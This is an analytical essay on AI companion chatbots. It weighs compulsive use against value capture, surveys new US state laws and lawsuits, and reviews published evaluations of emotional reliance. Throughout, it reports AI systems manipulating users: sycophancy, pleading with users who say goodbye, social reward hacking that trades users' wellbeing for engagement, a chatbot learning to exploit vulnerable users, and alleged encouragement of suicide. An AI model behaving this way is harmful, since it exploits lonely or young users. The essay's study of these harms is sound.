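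Even if Tom's standard for friendship really has changed, he doesn't clearly meet Nguyen's conditions, because the app just kept agreeing with him and never presented an explicit value. He would come closer if he had absorbed something like the sales pitch of Replika's chief executive, whom Kirk and colleagues quote asking how anyone could fail to love something "that is always there for you, that never criticises you". That pitch is an explicit and very simple account of a good partner. Without an explicit account like this, Tom is captured only if a standard can count as "presented" when a chatbot merely acts it out.

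Owen's companion use is neither compulsive nor a case of value capture. He is a widower who uses a companion in the evenings because he wants company while he cooks and practice at talking about his wife. He told the character to disagree with him when it had grounds to. Every couple of months he asks himself and his sister whether he now finds it easier to talk to other people, and he has twice changed how he uses the app as a result. In an article featured by the University of Chicago's Center for Practical Wisdom, the philosopher Valerie Tiberius argues that a companion can't be an ideal friend, because it can't care about anyone, but that a friendship can be useful or enjoyable without being ideal. Owen could accept all of this and keep using the app. His sister's part in the reviews matters because, if he held them with the companion instead, its answers could replace his own judgment.

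### When there is no score

Most people who use AI for companionship use general assistants, which have no levels to raise, and some dedicated companion apps have none either. If value capture required a number, such as a level, it would be at most a minor issue for AI companions.

Nguyen doesn't require value capture to involve a number. He says that metrics are "just a starting point" and that other forms of capture deserve study. He also gives a shorter definition without numbers, in which a person or group adopts an outside value as their own without adapting it to their situation. Tom could meet that definition.

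But much of Nguyen's paper explains why institutional metrics make bad personal values, and that explanation doesn't apply if we drop the number. Large institutions need figures that thousands of people can collect, compare and add up without knowing the local details, so they strip those details out. People then trust the figures too readily because they are crisp, and enjoy living by them because they make life as clear as a game. A chatbot's habit of agreeing has none of these features. Nobody can add it up, and Tom can't point to it when he has to justify himself to others. Anyone who claims that the habit captured him needs a different explanation of how it took hold and why he can't adapt it.

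The idea would also be less useful if it covered every standard people pick up from their friends, favourite novels and first bosses, often without examining it much. It might be sensible to speak of capture without a score only when the person can state the new standard, gives it as their reason for acting, and no longer checks it against anything else. Tom would qualify if he dropped his friend because "a real friend backs you up" and didn't consider the question any further, but not if he merely found her tiring.

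### Customising a character and tailoring a value

Nguyen objects that captured people get their values "off the rack", whereas AI companions are highly customised. Rauh and colleagues describe apps that let users set a character's appearance, backstory and even its thoughts. On the face of it, a user who does this is tailoring.

However, the user tailors the character rather than a value. Tailoring a value, in the sense that Nguyen takes from Millgram, means changing what you aim at after seeing how your life goes when you aim at it. Leah can give her companion green eyes and a degree in botany, but she can't change what the level counts, just as choosing a new strap for a FitBit doesn't make it count canoeing. And if a company trains one model to please its users, their companions may all tend to agree with them, however different the personalities seem.

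Customisation might even make tailoring harder. Millgram's method relies on bad feelings as a signal that a goal doesn't fit. A companion that soothes a user whenever she is bored or lonely could weaken that signal, so that she never asks why she feels that way. This differs from the problem Nguyen describes, in which institutional metrics fit badly because they ignore the individual. The companion would fit the user's mood on a given evening very closely, but the rest of her life much less well. Nobody appears to have tested whether companions have this effect.

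Some customisation does tailor a value. Owen changed what the conversations were for when he told his companion to disagree with him, and he did so after noticing what they had done for him. Customisation tailors a value when the user is guided by an aim of their own, so a long list of settings doesn't show that a user has done this.

The company can also undo a user's choices. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) argues that philosophers have wrongly treated these relationships as involving only two parties, and points to users who returned to a companion they had used for months or years and found a different entity. This weakens the claim that customising gives people control. But it is a separate worry from value capture, because a company can ruin Owen's companion overnight without changing what he values.

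### Can a company be captured?

Nguyen uses "agent" to include groups. He describes a philosophy department whose members agree that they want to foster curiosity but base their daily decisions on student evaluation scores because the scores are readily available. He also mentions newspapers that pursue clicks over their own sense of what is newsworthy. The same could happen to a companion company. Its founders might want lonely people to feel better but have no way to measure that, and after two years their weekly meetings might focus on how many users came back each day.

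Edelman and colleagues describe this as a loss of information at each level of an organisation. A user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric for the software, then "daily active users" for the company, then quarterly revenue for investors. Their example is a recommender system, and they offer no evidence about a particular company. AI companions would fit the description at least as well, because their product is connection.

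Nguyen borrows a comparison from the historian Theodore Porter that helps explain why the original wish gets lost. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was the amount of land needed to support a family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only somebody who knew the place could say how big it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, which suits a distant administrator but doesn't show whether a family could live on it. Daily returns are like acres, because they mean the same thing to an engineer, an executive and an investor who have never met a user. Whether the companion did a particular person any good is more like a hide, because judging it requires knowing that person.

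But a company that pursues a metric hasn't necessarily adopted it as a value. Nguyen makes this distinction when he discusses law schools. After the magazine US News & World Report began ranking them, a school that kept to a distinctive mission, such as serving a poor local community, would drop in the rankings and then lose donations and applicants. Most schools abandoned their missions. Nguyen says one could attribute this to perverse incentives, since administrators had to follow the rankings even if their own values hadn't changed. His clear example of value capture is the students who came to want the "best" school and let the ranking define "best". Companion companies face similar pressure to the law schools, and a manager who privately hates the retention target may still need to meet it to keep the company in business.

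One way to distinguish value capture from a response to incentives is to look at how people treat a metric when improving it brings no reward. Nguyen reports that governments competed to climb the United Nations' Human Development Index, although a higher place brought no reward and the index's creators had loudly warned that it was a gross oversimplification. Session length could serve as a similar test for companies that charge a flat monthly fee, since longer sessions cost them money. If their staff still celebrated longer sessions, value capture would explain this much better than incentives would. Daily returns are less revealing, because users who come back are more likely to renew.

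The public evidence about OpenAI is mixed. The company treats return visits as a proxy for how useful ChatGPT is. Whether this is application capture depends on whether staff keep checking the proxy against other evidence, and the company's description of its values would be the same either way. OpenAI seems to have relied too heavily on the proxy when it released the flattering GPT-4o update, which test users' return visits had helped to justify, but to have overruled it when it withdrew the update.

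A company can also undergo value capture only if it starts with a richer value that a metric could replace. Chai's researchers named engagement and retention as their goals from the start. They risked value capture if they cared about users' enjoyment and used long conversations as a proxy for it. If they only ever wanted long conversations, Nguyen's term doesn't apply to them, though other criticisms might.

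Value capture also does not quite describe staff who draw up their own target, which Nguyen calls value swamping. His slightly fictionalised example is a campaign to defend the humanities at his university. The staff settled on a 5% increase in posts and a more diverse faculty. Nguyen also wanted to push for creative work, but nobody could have tracked it over the years. A companion team that held a thoughtful workshop on user welfare might likewise choose a retention target because retention can be tracked over time.

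### Weakness of will, manipulation and social reward hacking

Dan's problem is better described as weakness of will, or acting against one's own better judgement, which is close to the opposite of value capture. Nguyen notes that people often buy gamified products to overcome weak wills, and that the products seem to work. A captured person, like Leah, who never misses a day, may have strong willpower but use it on the wrong thing.

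Manipulation is a way of influencing people, while capture is a condition they can end up in, so either can occur without the other. When a companion pleads with Dan not to log off and he stays another minute, it has manipulated him without changing what he values. The friends whose holiday revolved around their FitBits were captured, although nobody had tricked them. Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue in *Cruel companionship* that companions manipulate users emotionally. Adapting Lauren Berlant's idea of "cruel optimism", they also argue that companions promise intimacy while their structure rules out a genuinely reciprocal relationship. This second criticism would apply to Owen as much as to Leah, so it doesn't help to separate good use from bad. Owen could also reply that he never expected reciprocity.

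Kirk and colleagues' concept of social reward hacking best describes the connection between the companies and their users. In AI safety, reward hacking is when a system gets a high score in a way its makers didn't intend. The standard example is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clean up. In social reward hacking, an AI uses social and relational cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that put short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, ahead of the user's long-term psychological well-being. A companion that made a user lonelier and then earned top ratings for comforting her would be behaving much like the robot.

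Social reward hacking can happen without the company or the user intending it. Kirk and colleagues think it may be most worrying when nobody intends it, because people can at least recognise and guard against a swindler. They begin with a blogger who fell in love with a chatbot without expecting or wanting to, and who wrote of starting "to become addicted". The blogger also described feeling powerless, which sounds like compulsion, but nothing in the story suggests that the chatbot had supplied a new standard for judging relationships. Social reward hacking might therefore affect users differently, making one compulsive, capturing another's values, and making a third only slightly vainer.

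Kirk and colleagues propose socioaffective alignment as the remedy. Developers usually treat a person's goals as fixed in advance and independent of the AI, then train the AI to meet them. But in a long relationship, the AI also affects what the person wants and how they judge what they get. Socioaffective alignment would require developers to account for this influence when deciding whether the AI serves its user well. Kirk and colleagues describe three conflicts within the user: between present and future interests, between the user's own choices and the system's influence on them, and between AI companionship and human bonds. Dan's trouble is mostly about present and future interests, and Tom's is about human bonds. Leah's case shows why influence over a person's choices is the hardest to deal with. Kirk and colleagues admit that it remains difficult to tell a legitimate change of preference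 from undue influence.

These descriptions can all be true of one product. A company that has come to care only about how many users return each day might train its model to raise that number. The model might then learn to plead with users who say goodbye, and Dan might stay up until two talking to it. Here the company's values have been captured, the model is hacking its reward, and Dan is at worst weak-willed.

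### Why asking for endorsement can miss capture

Suppose a researcher gave all four users a day away from their companions, told them what is known about the effects, and asked whether they had tried to stop and whether they approved of their use.

| User | Tried to stop and failed | Approves of the use | Captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | Yes, every week | No | No |
| Leah | No, she has never tried | Yes | Yes |
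| Tom | No, he has never tried | Probably | Only on the wider reading |
| Owen | No, he takes breaks easily | Yes | No |

The questions identify Dan but don't distinguish Leah from Owen. Leah answers honestly and has the facts right. She concludes that her year went well because she rose from level 3 to level 41. A day away doesn't change her answer, because she still judges the year by her level. Nguyen remarks that a captured person can be wholehearted and energised, and is "simplified" rather than divided against themselves. A question about approval identifies Dan and Frankfurt's unwilling addict because both are divided in this way.

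Failed attempts to cut back are the sign of compulsion, but they don't reveal value capture either, because someone who sees no reason to cut back never tries. If Leah later stopped caring about the level but found that she kept opening the app, she would begin to show up in the data as compulsive just as the capture ended.

Nguyen tells Dialectic that he rejects the view, common in economics, that people are well off when they get what they say they want. He links value capture to adaptive preferences, which people form by limiting their wishes to what is available. In his example, most people earn $20,000 and want $60,000, and one could satisfy them by raising their incomes or by getting them to want less. A companion company could similarly raise its satisfaction scores by improving its chatbot or by teaching users to want less from companionship.

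This reasoning could easily turn into contempt for users. If a sincere "yes" doesn't settle the matter, a critic can claim that anyone whose tastes seem odd is captured. Nguyen's best protection against this is his view that the right values depend on the person and their circumstances, and that the evidence comes from the person's own life. For example, his captured walkers pursue their step counts even when it hurts their knees and exhausts their spirit. So an observer who suspects that Leah is captured should look for signs that she herself would recognise, such as boredom with conversations she used to love, and should drop the suspicion if there are none.

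More specific questions might identify her. A researcher could ask how she can tell that a week with her companion has gone well, or compare her answer with what she wrote when she signed up. The app could also hide the level for a month. Owen wouldn't notice, but a captured user might find that she had little idea what to talk about.

A company that turned the answers into an "endorsement score" and rewarded its staff for raising it would face Nguyen's problem again. He told Science Friday that people often respond to a bad metric by looking for a more accurate one, but that he came to doubt one always exists, because some things can't be measured. He thinks metrics systematically miss things that take judgement to assess and that different people would count differently. Whether a friendship is going well seems a fair example.

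## What do laws and lawsuits demand of companion chatbots?

American laws on companion chatbots require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to respond when someone mentions suicide. The newest laws also bar companies from offering certain features to children. Adults get little beyond the first two protections, and none of the main statutes defines compulsive use.

Nearly all of these laws are recent. New York's first companion law took effect in November 2025, and California's, SB 243, in January 2026. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted twelve states with such laws by September 1, 2026. Two stricter laws for children followed. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 (Adam's Law) on September 10, and New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on October 28.

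These laws cover much more than apps like Replika. California's definition includes any chatbot "capable of meeting a user's social needs" that can keep up a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to include some general-purpose chatbots. New York's new law is broader still and applies to almost any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", with exceptions for narrow business tools.

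### Disclosure and crisis protocols

In California, a company must tell users of any age that a chatbot is artificial if "a reasonable person" would otherwise take it for a human. New York's 2025 law requires a notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* confirms that the New York law covers all users. Washington State goes furthest by requiring companies to stop their chatbots from expressly telling anyone that they are human.

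Disclosure probably does little for people who can't stop, judging by De Freitas and colleagues' farewell experiment. Break reminders at least target overuse, and SB 243 required one every three hours for users the company knew to be minors. Adam's Law deletes that rule from January 1, 2027, but its replacement doesn't start until July 1. As written, the law appears to leave six months in which California requires no break reminders for children.

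All twelve states also require a crisis protocol, and most make it a condition of operating. California companies must keep a companion "from engaging with users unless the operator maintains a protocol" for suicidal or self-harm content. This requirement protects adults as well. SB 243 also requires companies to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, as Davis Polk's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* explains. From July 2027, a company that detects a credible and imminent threat to a child must either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line.

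Some states require companies to do more than refer users to a crisis line. Oregon requires them to use "clinical best practices and expertise" in deciding how to help someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after seeing crisis resources. Several states extend their protocols to eating disorders, violence or severe emotional crises. But a user who tells a companion that he has tried all month to delete it wouldn't trigger a typical protocol unless he also mentioned harming himself.

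### New York's twelve unsafe features

From January 1, 2027, companies in New York may not provide twelve kinds of features to users under 18. The list below summarizes the final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026).

| | What the feature does |
|---|---|
| (a) | Suggests that the companion is "human, alive, or experiences human emotions" |
| (b) | States or implies a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them |
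| (c) | Presents replies as the companion's own opinions or as "emotional appeals" |
| (d) | Engages in "flattery or sycophancy" |
| (e) | Raises the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response |
| (f) | Uses health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago |
| (g) | Deceives minors about the companion's mechanical, non-sentient nature |
| (h) | Simulates companionship, or deceives minors, in another way that the attorney general names by regulation |
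| (i) | Promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse |
| (j) | Encourages secrecy, isolation or avoiding help |
| (k) | Optimises engagement in ways that "supersede" the companion's safety guardrails |
| (l) | Produces sexually explicit material |

The law applies to behaviour "at any point" in an interaction, so a single reply might be a violation. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The remedies include court orders, damages, repayment of profits, the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it, and penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), the bill as first introduced, would also have let injured people sue. If a chatbot had encouraged someone to harm themselves and they did, a court would have presumed that the chatbot contributed to the harm unless the company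 could show otherwise. That draft also banned chatbots from calling themselves "I". Lawmakers dropped these provisions, but they widened the rule on flattery, which had originally covered only flattery that took priority over the user's safety.

The bill was partly a response to chatbots that make users feel guilty about leaving. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, reports that the sponsor's memo described chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them, making the users feel guilty enough to stay. None of the twelve categories mentions guilt or goodbyes, but a companion that wrote "Please don't leave, I need you!" would probably still break the law by claiming to have feelings and making an emotional appeal.

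The reply that kept people longest in the farewell experiment is harder to fit into the list. A hint such as "before you go, I want to say one more thing" claims no feelings and makes no obvious appeal to the user's. Category (k) applies only if the reply overrides a safety guardrail, and a company may have no guardrail about goodbyes. The list also doesn't cover most game-like rewards. A daily coin bonus isn't flattery or an emotional appeal, so a fifteen-year-old in New York could probably still chase her companion's level, as the invented user Leah does.

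### California's "reasonable measures" and time limits

Adam's Law also lists behaviours that companions should avoid with children, but it requires only "reasonable measures" to prevent them. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the final text. Several items concern dependence fairly directly. A companion shouldn't discourage a child from taking breaks, suggest that the child "needs to return frequently", encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support, or ask for gifts and purchases to keep the relationship going. It also shouldn't express romantic interest, claim a special understanding of the child, or help the child hide their use. The item on breaks comes closer than anything in New York's law to banning companions from pressing users to stay when they say goodbye.

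A California company can point to its precautions if its chatbot gives a reply they were meant to prevent. Brinsa argues that New York offers no comparable option, because its rule concerns what the chatbot did with a particular child.

By default, California also limits children to one hour with a companion at a stretch and two hours a day. Push notifications and memory of earlier conversations are also off by default, though some memory is allowed from age 16. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. Parents of children under 16 can turn the companion off entirely.

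The two-hour daily limit would allow the teenager in the Drexel study who logged 89 hours of screen time in a week at most 14 hours a week with any one company's chatbots. But it applies to each company separately, so a teenager could spend two hours on Character.AI and then two more on ChatGPT. A child who talks to a companion for forty minutes a day and keeps failing to give it up would never reach the limit.

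Most of the other state laws address rewards for engagement, but again only for minors. Tobey and colleagues list points and rewards as examples of the manipulation that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent. These provisions would help a young Leah more than either of the two famous laws. A New York bill would have gone further by requiring reasonable steps against rewards "at unpredictable intervals", the pattern slot machines use, according to ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over Regulation with State Legislation* (2025). An earlier version of SB 243 seems to have contained a similar rule, judging by the summary on BillTrack50.

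### Risk assessments and audits

From July 2027, a company that lets children in California use its companion chatbot must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially changed version. It must evaluate four kinds of harm, describe its methods, and act to reduce the risks it finds. One of the four, "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child", might cover a child who was miserable about being unable to stop, but it would not cover mild compulsion. The "reasonable child" standard could also exclude unusually vulnerable children. That would be a serious gap, because experiments by Williams and colleagues showed that a chatbot can learn to treat most users well and exploit a few.

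An independent auditor must then check whether the company is complying. The first audits are due by January 1, 2029, and then every two years. The company publishes a high-level summary and sends a fuller one to the attorney general, who can request the complete report but must keep it confidential. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Dedicated companion apps probably earn much less than that, so the audits will initially cover OpenAI and Google but perhaps not Replika.

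Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue, though emotional harm has to amount to serious distress. Earlier, tougher versions included punitive damages and a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk to minors, according to the legislative record kept by CalMatters (2026).

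None of this covers adults as such. But a company that doesn't want to check ages can apply the child protections to everyone, and adults would then get the two-hour limit too.

### Twelve state laws compared

The table draws on Tobey and colleagues and shows state law as of September 1, 2026, before the two autumn laws. Every state in it requires disclosure and a crisis protocol for users of all ages.

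| State | In force | Extra duties for minors | What stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | Yes | Adam's Law replaces the duties for minors in 2027 |
| Colorado | 2027 | Yes | Companies must estimate users' ages; chatbots can't pose as doctors, dietitians or lawyers |
| Connecticut | 2027 | Yes | No companion for minors if it is foreseeably capable of listed harms |
| Georgia | 2027 | Yes | Age estimation in proportion to the risk of sexual content |
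| Hawaii | Yes | Yes | No exception for business chatbots; "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts |
| Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | 2027 | Yes | Cover any bot that simulates human conversation, as Colorado and Connecticut also do |
| New York | Yes | No | S9051B adds duties for minors in 2027 |
| Oregon | 2027 | Yes | Clinical standards for repeated crises |
| Rhode Island | 2027 | No | The same duties whatever the user's age |
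| Washington | 2027 | Yes | Chatbots can't claim to be human to any user |

Connecticut's approach resembles the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), which would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that year.

### Federal and foreign rules

Congress has been slower than the states. When New York's law passed, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) described Congress as doing little to regulate AI, while President Trump warned the states against regulating it. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. In April 2026, Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced the milder CHATBOT Act, which would let parents set time limits and turn off rewards and notifications.

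In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, ordered seven companies to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test their companions for harm. The companies included Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that the FTC and the states could act against dangerous chatbots under existing consumer law.

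China's internet regulator took the most direct approach to overuse. In December 2025 it published draft rules on human-like interactive AI that covered adults as well as children. Companies would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and could not obstruct anyone who wanted to leave. They would also have to assess how dependent users were and intervene if they found signs of addiction. This last duty goes beyond any in the American laws, but it would require companies to monitor people's emotional state in private conversations.

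Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned manipulative techniques that materially distort behaviour and cause significant harm. Those conditions are hard to prove for a companion that only keeps someone up late. The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, meant to address addictive design across consumer products.

Italy's privacy regulator has used data protection law against Replika. In February 2023, it ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In April 2025, it fined Luka €5 million for violations concerning the legal basis for using people's data, the privacy policy and the lack of age checks. The regulator didn't have to decide whether anyone was dependent on Replika to find these violations.

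### What the lawsuits allege

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become dependent on the app, lost sleep over it, and looked for other devices when his parents took his phone away. If true, this would be better evidence of compulsion than hours of use. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed, which meant only that they were legally plausible. Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle her suit and several similar ones in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app had made him dependent.

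Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide and that OpenAI deliberately designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence through memory, simulated empathy and flattery. OpenAI denies responsibility. Senator Steve Padilla wrote Adam's Law, the California law named after Adam. His office describes the death as coming "after coaching by ChatGPT", which is the family's claim and not a court's finding.

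Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Levy reports that they accuse it of breaking consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the complaints allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users. The states can win a deception claim by comparing what OpenAI told the public with what it knew, without proving that any particular user was unable to stop.

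### Objections and replies

Age checks attract the most opposition. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the technology think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) objects that they make companies collect more personal information from everyone. Ambrose would rather let parents mark a device as a child's and have the device signal this to apps. California already takes a similar approach. Operating systems there will collect an age when someone sets up an account and pass apps an age bracket, although web users may still face a facial scan or an ID check. New York's law requires companies to offer more than one way to check age, including one that avoids government ID or preserves anonymity, and to delete the information immediately afterward.

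For adults who want a companion, these safeguards only partly answer the objection. The New York law lets verified adults use every feature on the list, but an adult who won't verify gets the child's version (Popular AI, 2026, *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*). Maureen, the invented user who is housebound and wants to keep her Replika, would have to prove her age to keep hearing that it had missed her. Many companion users are already ashamed of the relationship and may not trust a promise to delete their details. The burden still seems fairly small if the check happens once and works as the law describes. The check doesn't help Dan, who wants to stop and can't, because he is an adult and would pass it.

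Ambrose also objects to bans, time limits and what the ITIF report calls the "addiction" narrative. ITIF had earlier noted that people voiced the same fears about television and video games. *SB 1119*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, says instead that many studies point to the "addictive nature" of companions. That overstates the evidence, since the trials show modest attachment and the accounts of addiction come mostly from people who sought out a forum. But the two sides disagree less than it seems. ITIF accepts that gambling-like rewards exploit children, and Ambrose wants parents to be able to set time limits. California also lets parents set them, and differs mainly in giving every child a default limit of two hours.

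Another complaint is that companies will face a different law in every state. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 states in one year. Defenders can reply that states are acting because Congress hasn't, and that some of the conflict is avoidable. Eichen and Leong expect largely the same age-estimation methods to meet both California's and Colorado's requirements, and Adam's Law lets a company reuse a similar risk assessment made for another state. New York's list and California's are harder to reconcile.

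The most convincing objections concern the wording of New York's list. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked Hochul to veto the bill because terms such as "flattery" are too vague to follow and could eliminate personalised tutoring. It also warned that children might move to unregulated foreign apps. The Business Council of New York State adds that poorer students, who may use AI in place of a private tutor, would lose the most. An industry lobby has reason to exaggerate, but the Future of Privacy Forum raises similar doubts. Brinsa reports the Forum's example of a child who mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. The rule on personal information might stop the chatbot from using the earlier message to warn the child.

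Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the state's lower house, answered the opposition by pointing to deaths such as Adam Raine's. He told Bloomberg Government that lawmakers could no longer look parents in the eyes and tell them "we are not taking the safety of their children seriously". This is a good argument for having a law, and particularly for the categories on suicide and secrecy, but it doesn't explain why the law should treat "that's a smart question" as a hazard. The attorney general can issue regulations, which could clarify cases like the peanut allergy before a company has to guess.

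Free speech is the objection most likely to reach a court. Tech:NYC, a group whose members include Google and Meta, says the law's vague language raises First Amendment concerns. The Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children in 2011, but in 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. New York's provision on sexual material looks more like the Texas law, while its bans on opinions and flattery look more like the California one. Defenders can argue that the state is regulating a product's design, as it would a toy's. In the Garcia case, the judge declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech at that early stage, so the question remains open.

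### Does any rule measure compulsive use?

None of the main American statutes addresses whether users have tried and failed to cut back. New York regulates what a chatbot says, and California adds rules on time, settings and paperwork. The rule against encouraging "reliance" also concerns the chatbot's behaviour, so it would apply even if a child wasn't reliant on the chatbot. Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) describes a separate California law, signed on the same day, that uses the word "addictive", but that law covers feeds and autoplay on social media. A proposal on the New York State Senate's site would require companies to warn people that a companion "can foster dependency", but not to measure whether it does.

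There are good reasons to regulate features instead. An inspector can check whether an app sends notifications, but not whether a child wants to stop using it. A ban on a feature can also take effect before anyone is harmed, whereas a rule about compulsion would apply only once someone was struggling. And a company that had to detect compulsive users, as the Chinese draft proposed, would need to monitor all its users closely.

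But a feature is a good stand-in for the problem only to the extent that evidence connects the two. At least some experimental evidence does so for constant agreement and emotional appeals, but nobody has shown that a twelve-hour limit on memory makes a companion easier to leave. In the British trial, memory made little difference to attachment. A company could comply with every item in both states and still have many young users who wanted to quit and couldn't.

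A direct measure of compulsive use could most easily enter the law through California's risk assessment. Companies must explain how they evaluated psychological harm, which benchmarks they consulted and, if they used only public ones, why they ran no tests of their own. A company could measure users' failed attempts to cut back, but the law so far doesn't require it to.

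## Could product evaluations separate endorsed use from compulsive use?

Product evaluations could partly separate endorsed use from compulsive use. Economists have already estimated how much social media use comes from poor self-control, and most of their methods would work for AI companions. The tests that AI companies publish don't separate the two. They grade a chatbot's replies and don't measure what happens to the people who read them.

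### What OpenAI tests

OpenAI uses the term "emotional reliance" for unhealthy dependence on a chatbot or attachment to it. It first published scores for this in the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to the model's safety report. The company collected difficult conversations, had ChatGPT's default model answer them, and used another language model to judge whether each answer broke OpenAI's rules. The share of answers that followed the rules rose from 50.7% for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to 97.6% for the October version.

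That overstates the improvement most users would have noticed. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent normal traffic. Suppose two models each fail in 5% of ordinary conversations, but in different ones. On a test made from the first model's failures, the second would look almost perfect. OpenAI says the October update reduced unsatisfactory responses in its work on mental and emotional distress by 65% to 80%. With GPT-5.1, it made emotional reliance part of its standard checks before release.

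In a newer test, a language model plays a difficult user over a long conversation. The simulated user reacts to the chatbot, and OpenAI grades every reply instead of only the last. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for an August update, compares six models on this test and five on a separate test with stricter rules for users under 18.

| Model | Emotional reliance, simulated users | Emotional reliance, under-18 test |
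|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.987 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.965 | 0.927 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May update) | 0.988 | 0.944 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (June update) | 0.989 | 0.937 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 0.961 | 0.921 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | 0.965 | 0.927 |

OpenAI considers Sol's lower scores comparable to the June model's because the differences weren't statistically significant. But small differences in per-message scores can matter in a long conversation. If each reply carried an independent 3.9% risk of breaking the rules, 55% of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one bad reply. At the June model's rate of 1.1%, 20% would. The true figures would be lower if, as is probable, bad replies cluster in certain conversations. The test cases are also deliberately hard. OpenAI also tried the new model on live users and saw no increase in bad replies about emotional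 reliance.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in tests with simulated users and in all six categories of the under-18 test: emotional reliance, self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. The largest gains were in eating disorders and age-restricted goods. OpenAI trains the model not to engage in romantic roleplay with users it believes are under 18 or present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships. With users of any age, the model is not supposed to encourage an exclusive relationship or one that creates dependence.

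The smaller GPT-6 models also did better than their predecessors on emotional reliance in the under-18 test, but they were not significantly better in the test with simulated users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which reports on an October update to those models, keeps both tests and adds one called MentalHealthBench.

### What outsiders test

Independent benchmarks cover more companies. For *DarkBench* (2025), Kran and colleagues wrote 660 prompts to test chatbots for six kinds of manipulative behaviour, including sycophancy and "user retention", meaning attempts to befriend the user in ways that misrepresent what a chatbot is. Language models graded the answers from 14 models and found manipulation in an average of 48% of answers. For user retention, the rate reached 97% in Meta's Llama 3 70B.

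*INTIMA* (2025), by Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face, is more directly about companionship. Its 368 prompts imitate things that users tell companions, and graders label each answer as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary or staying neutral. All four models tested reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries, though they differed in how and when. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the results are a poor guide to current products.

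The newest outside test is much less favourable to OpenAI than the company's own scores. In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, promising protections that included less "friend"-like behaviour. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October, used more than 4,000 prompts from before and after the launch and rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for anyone under 18. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, but other protections failed, and some worked worse after the launch. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to parents, but the parents received no alerts.

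OpenAI and the institute can both be right, because a model can follow the rules in most test conversations while the product around it fails. The institute also tested things that OpenAI's scores don't cover, such as the alerts.

### What these tests miss

All these tests grade what the product does. Suppose a chatbot writes, "Good to hear from you. How was your day?" The reply is fine, and Owen, the invented widower who reviews his companion use with his sister, might be glad of it. Dan, who deletes his app every Sunday and reinstalls it by Tuesday, could read the same words at the start of another evening he will regret. He could stay up until two every night using a chatbot that scores 1.0 on emotional reliance.

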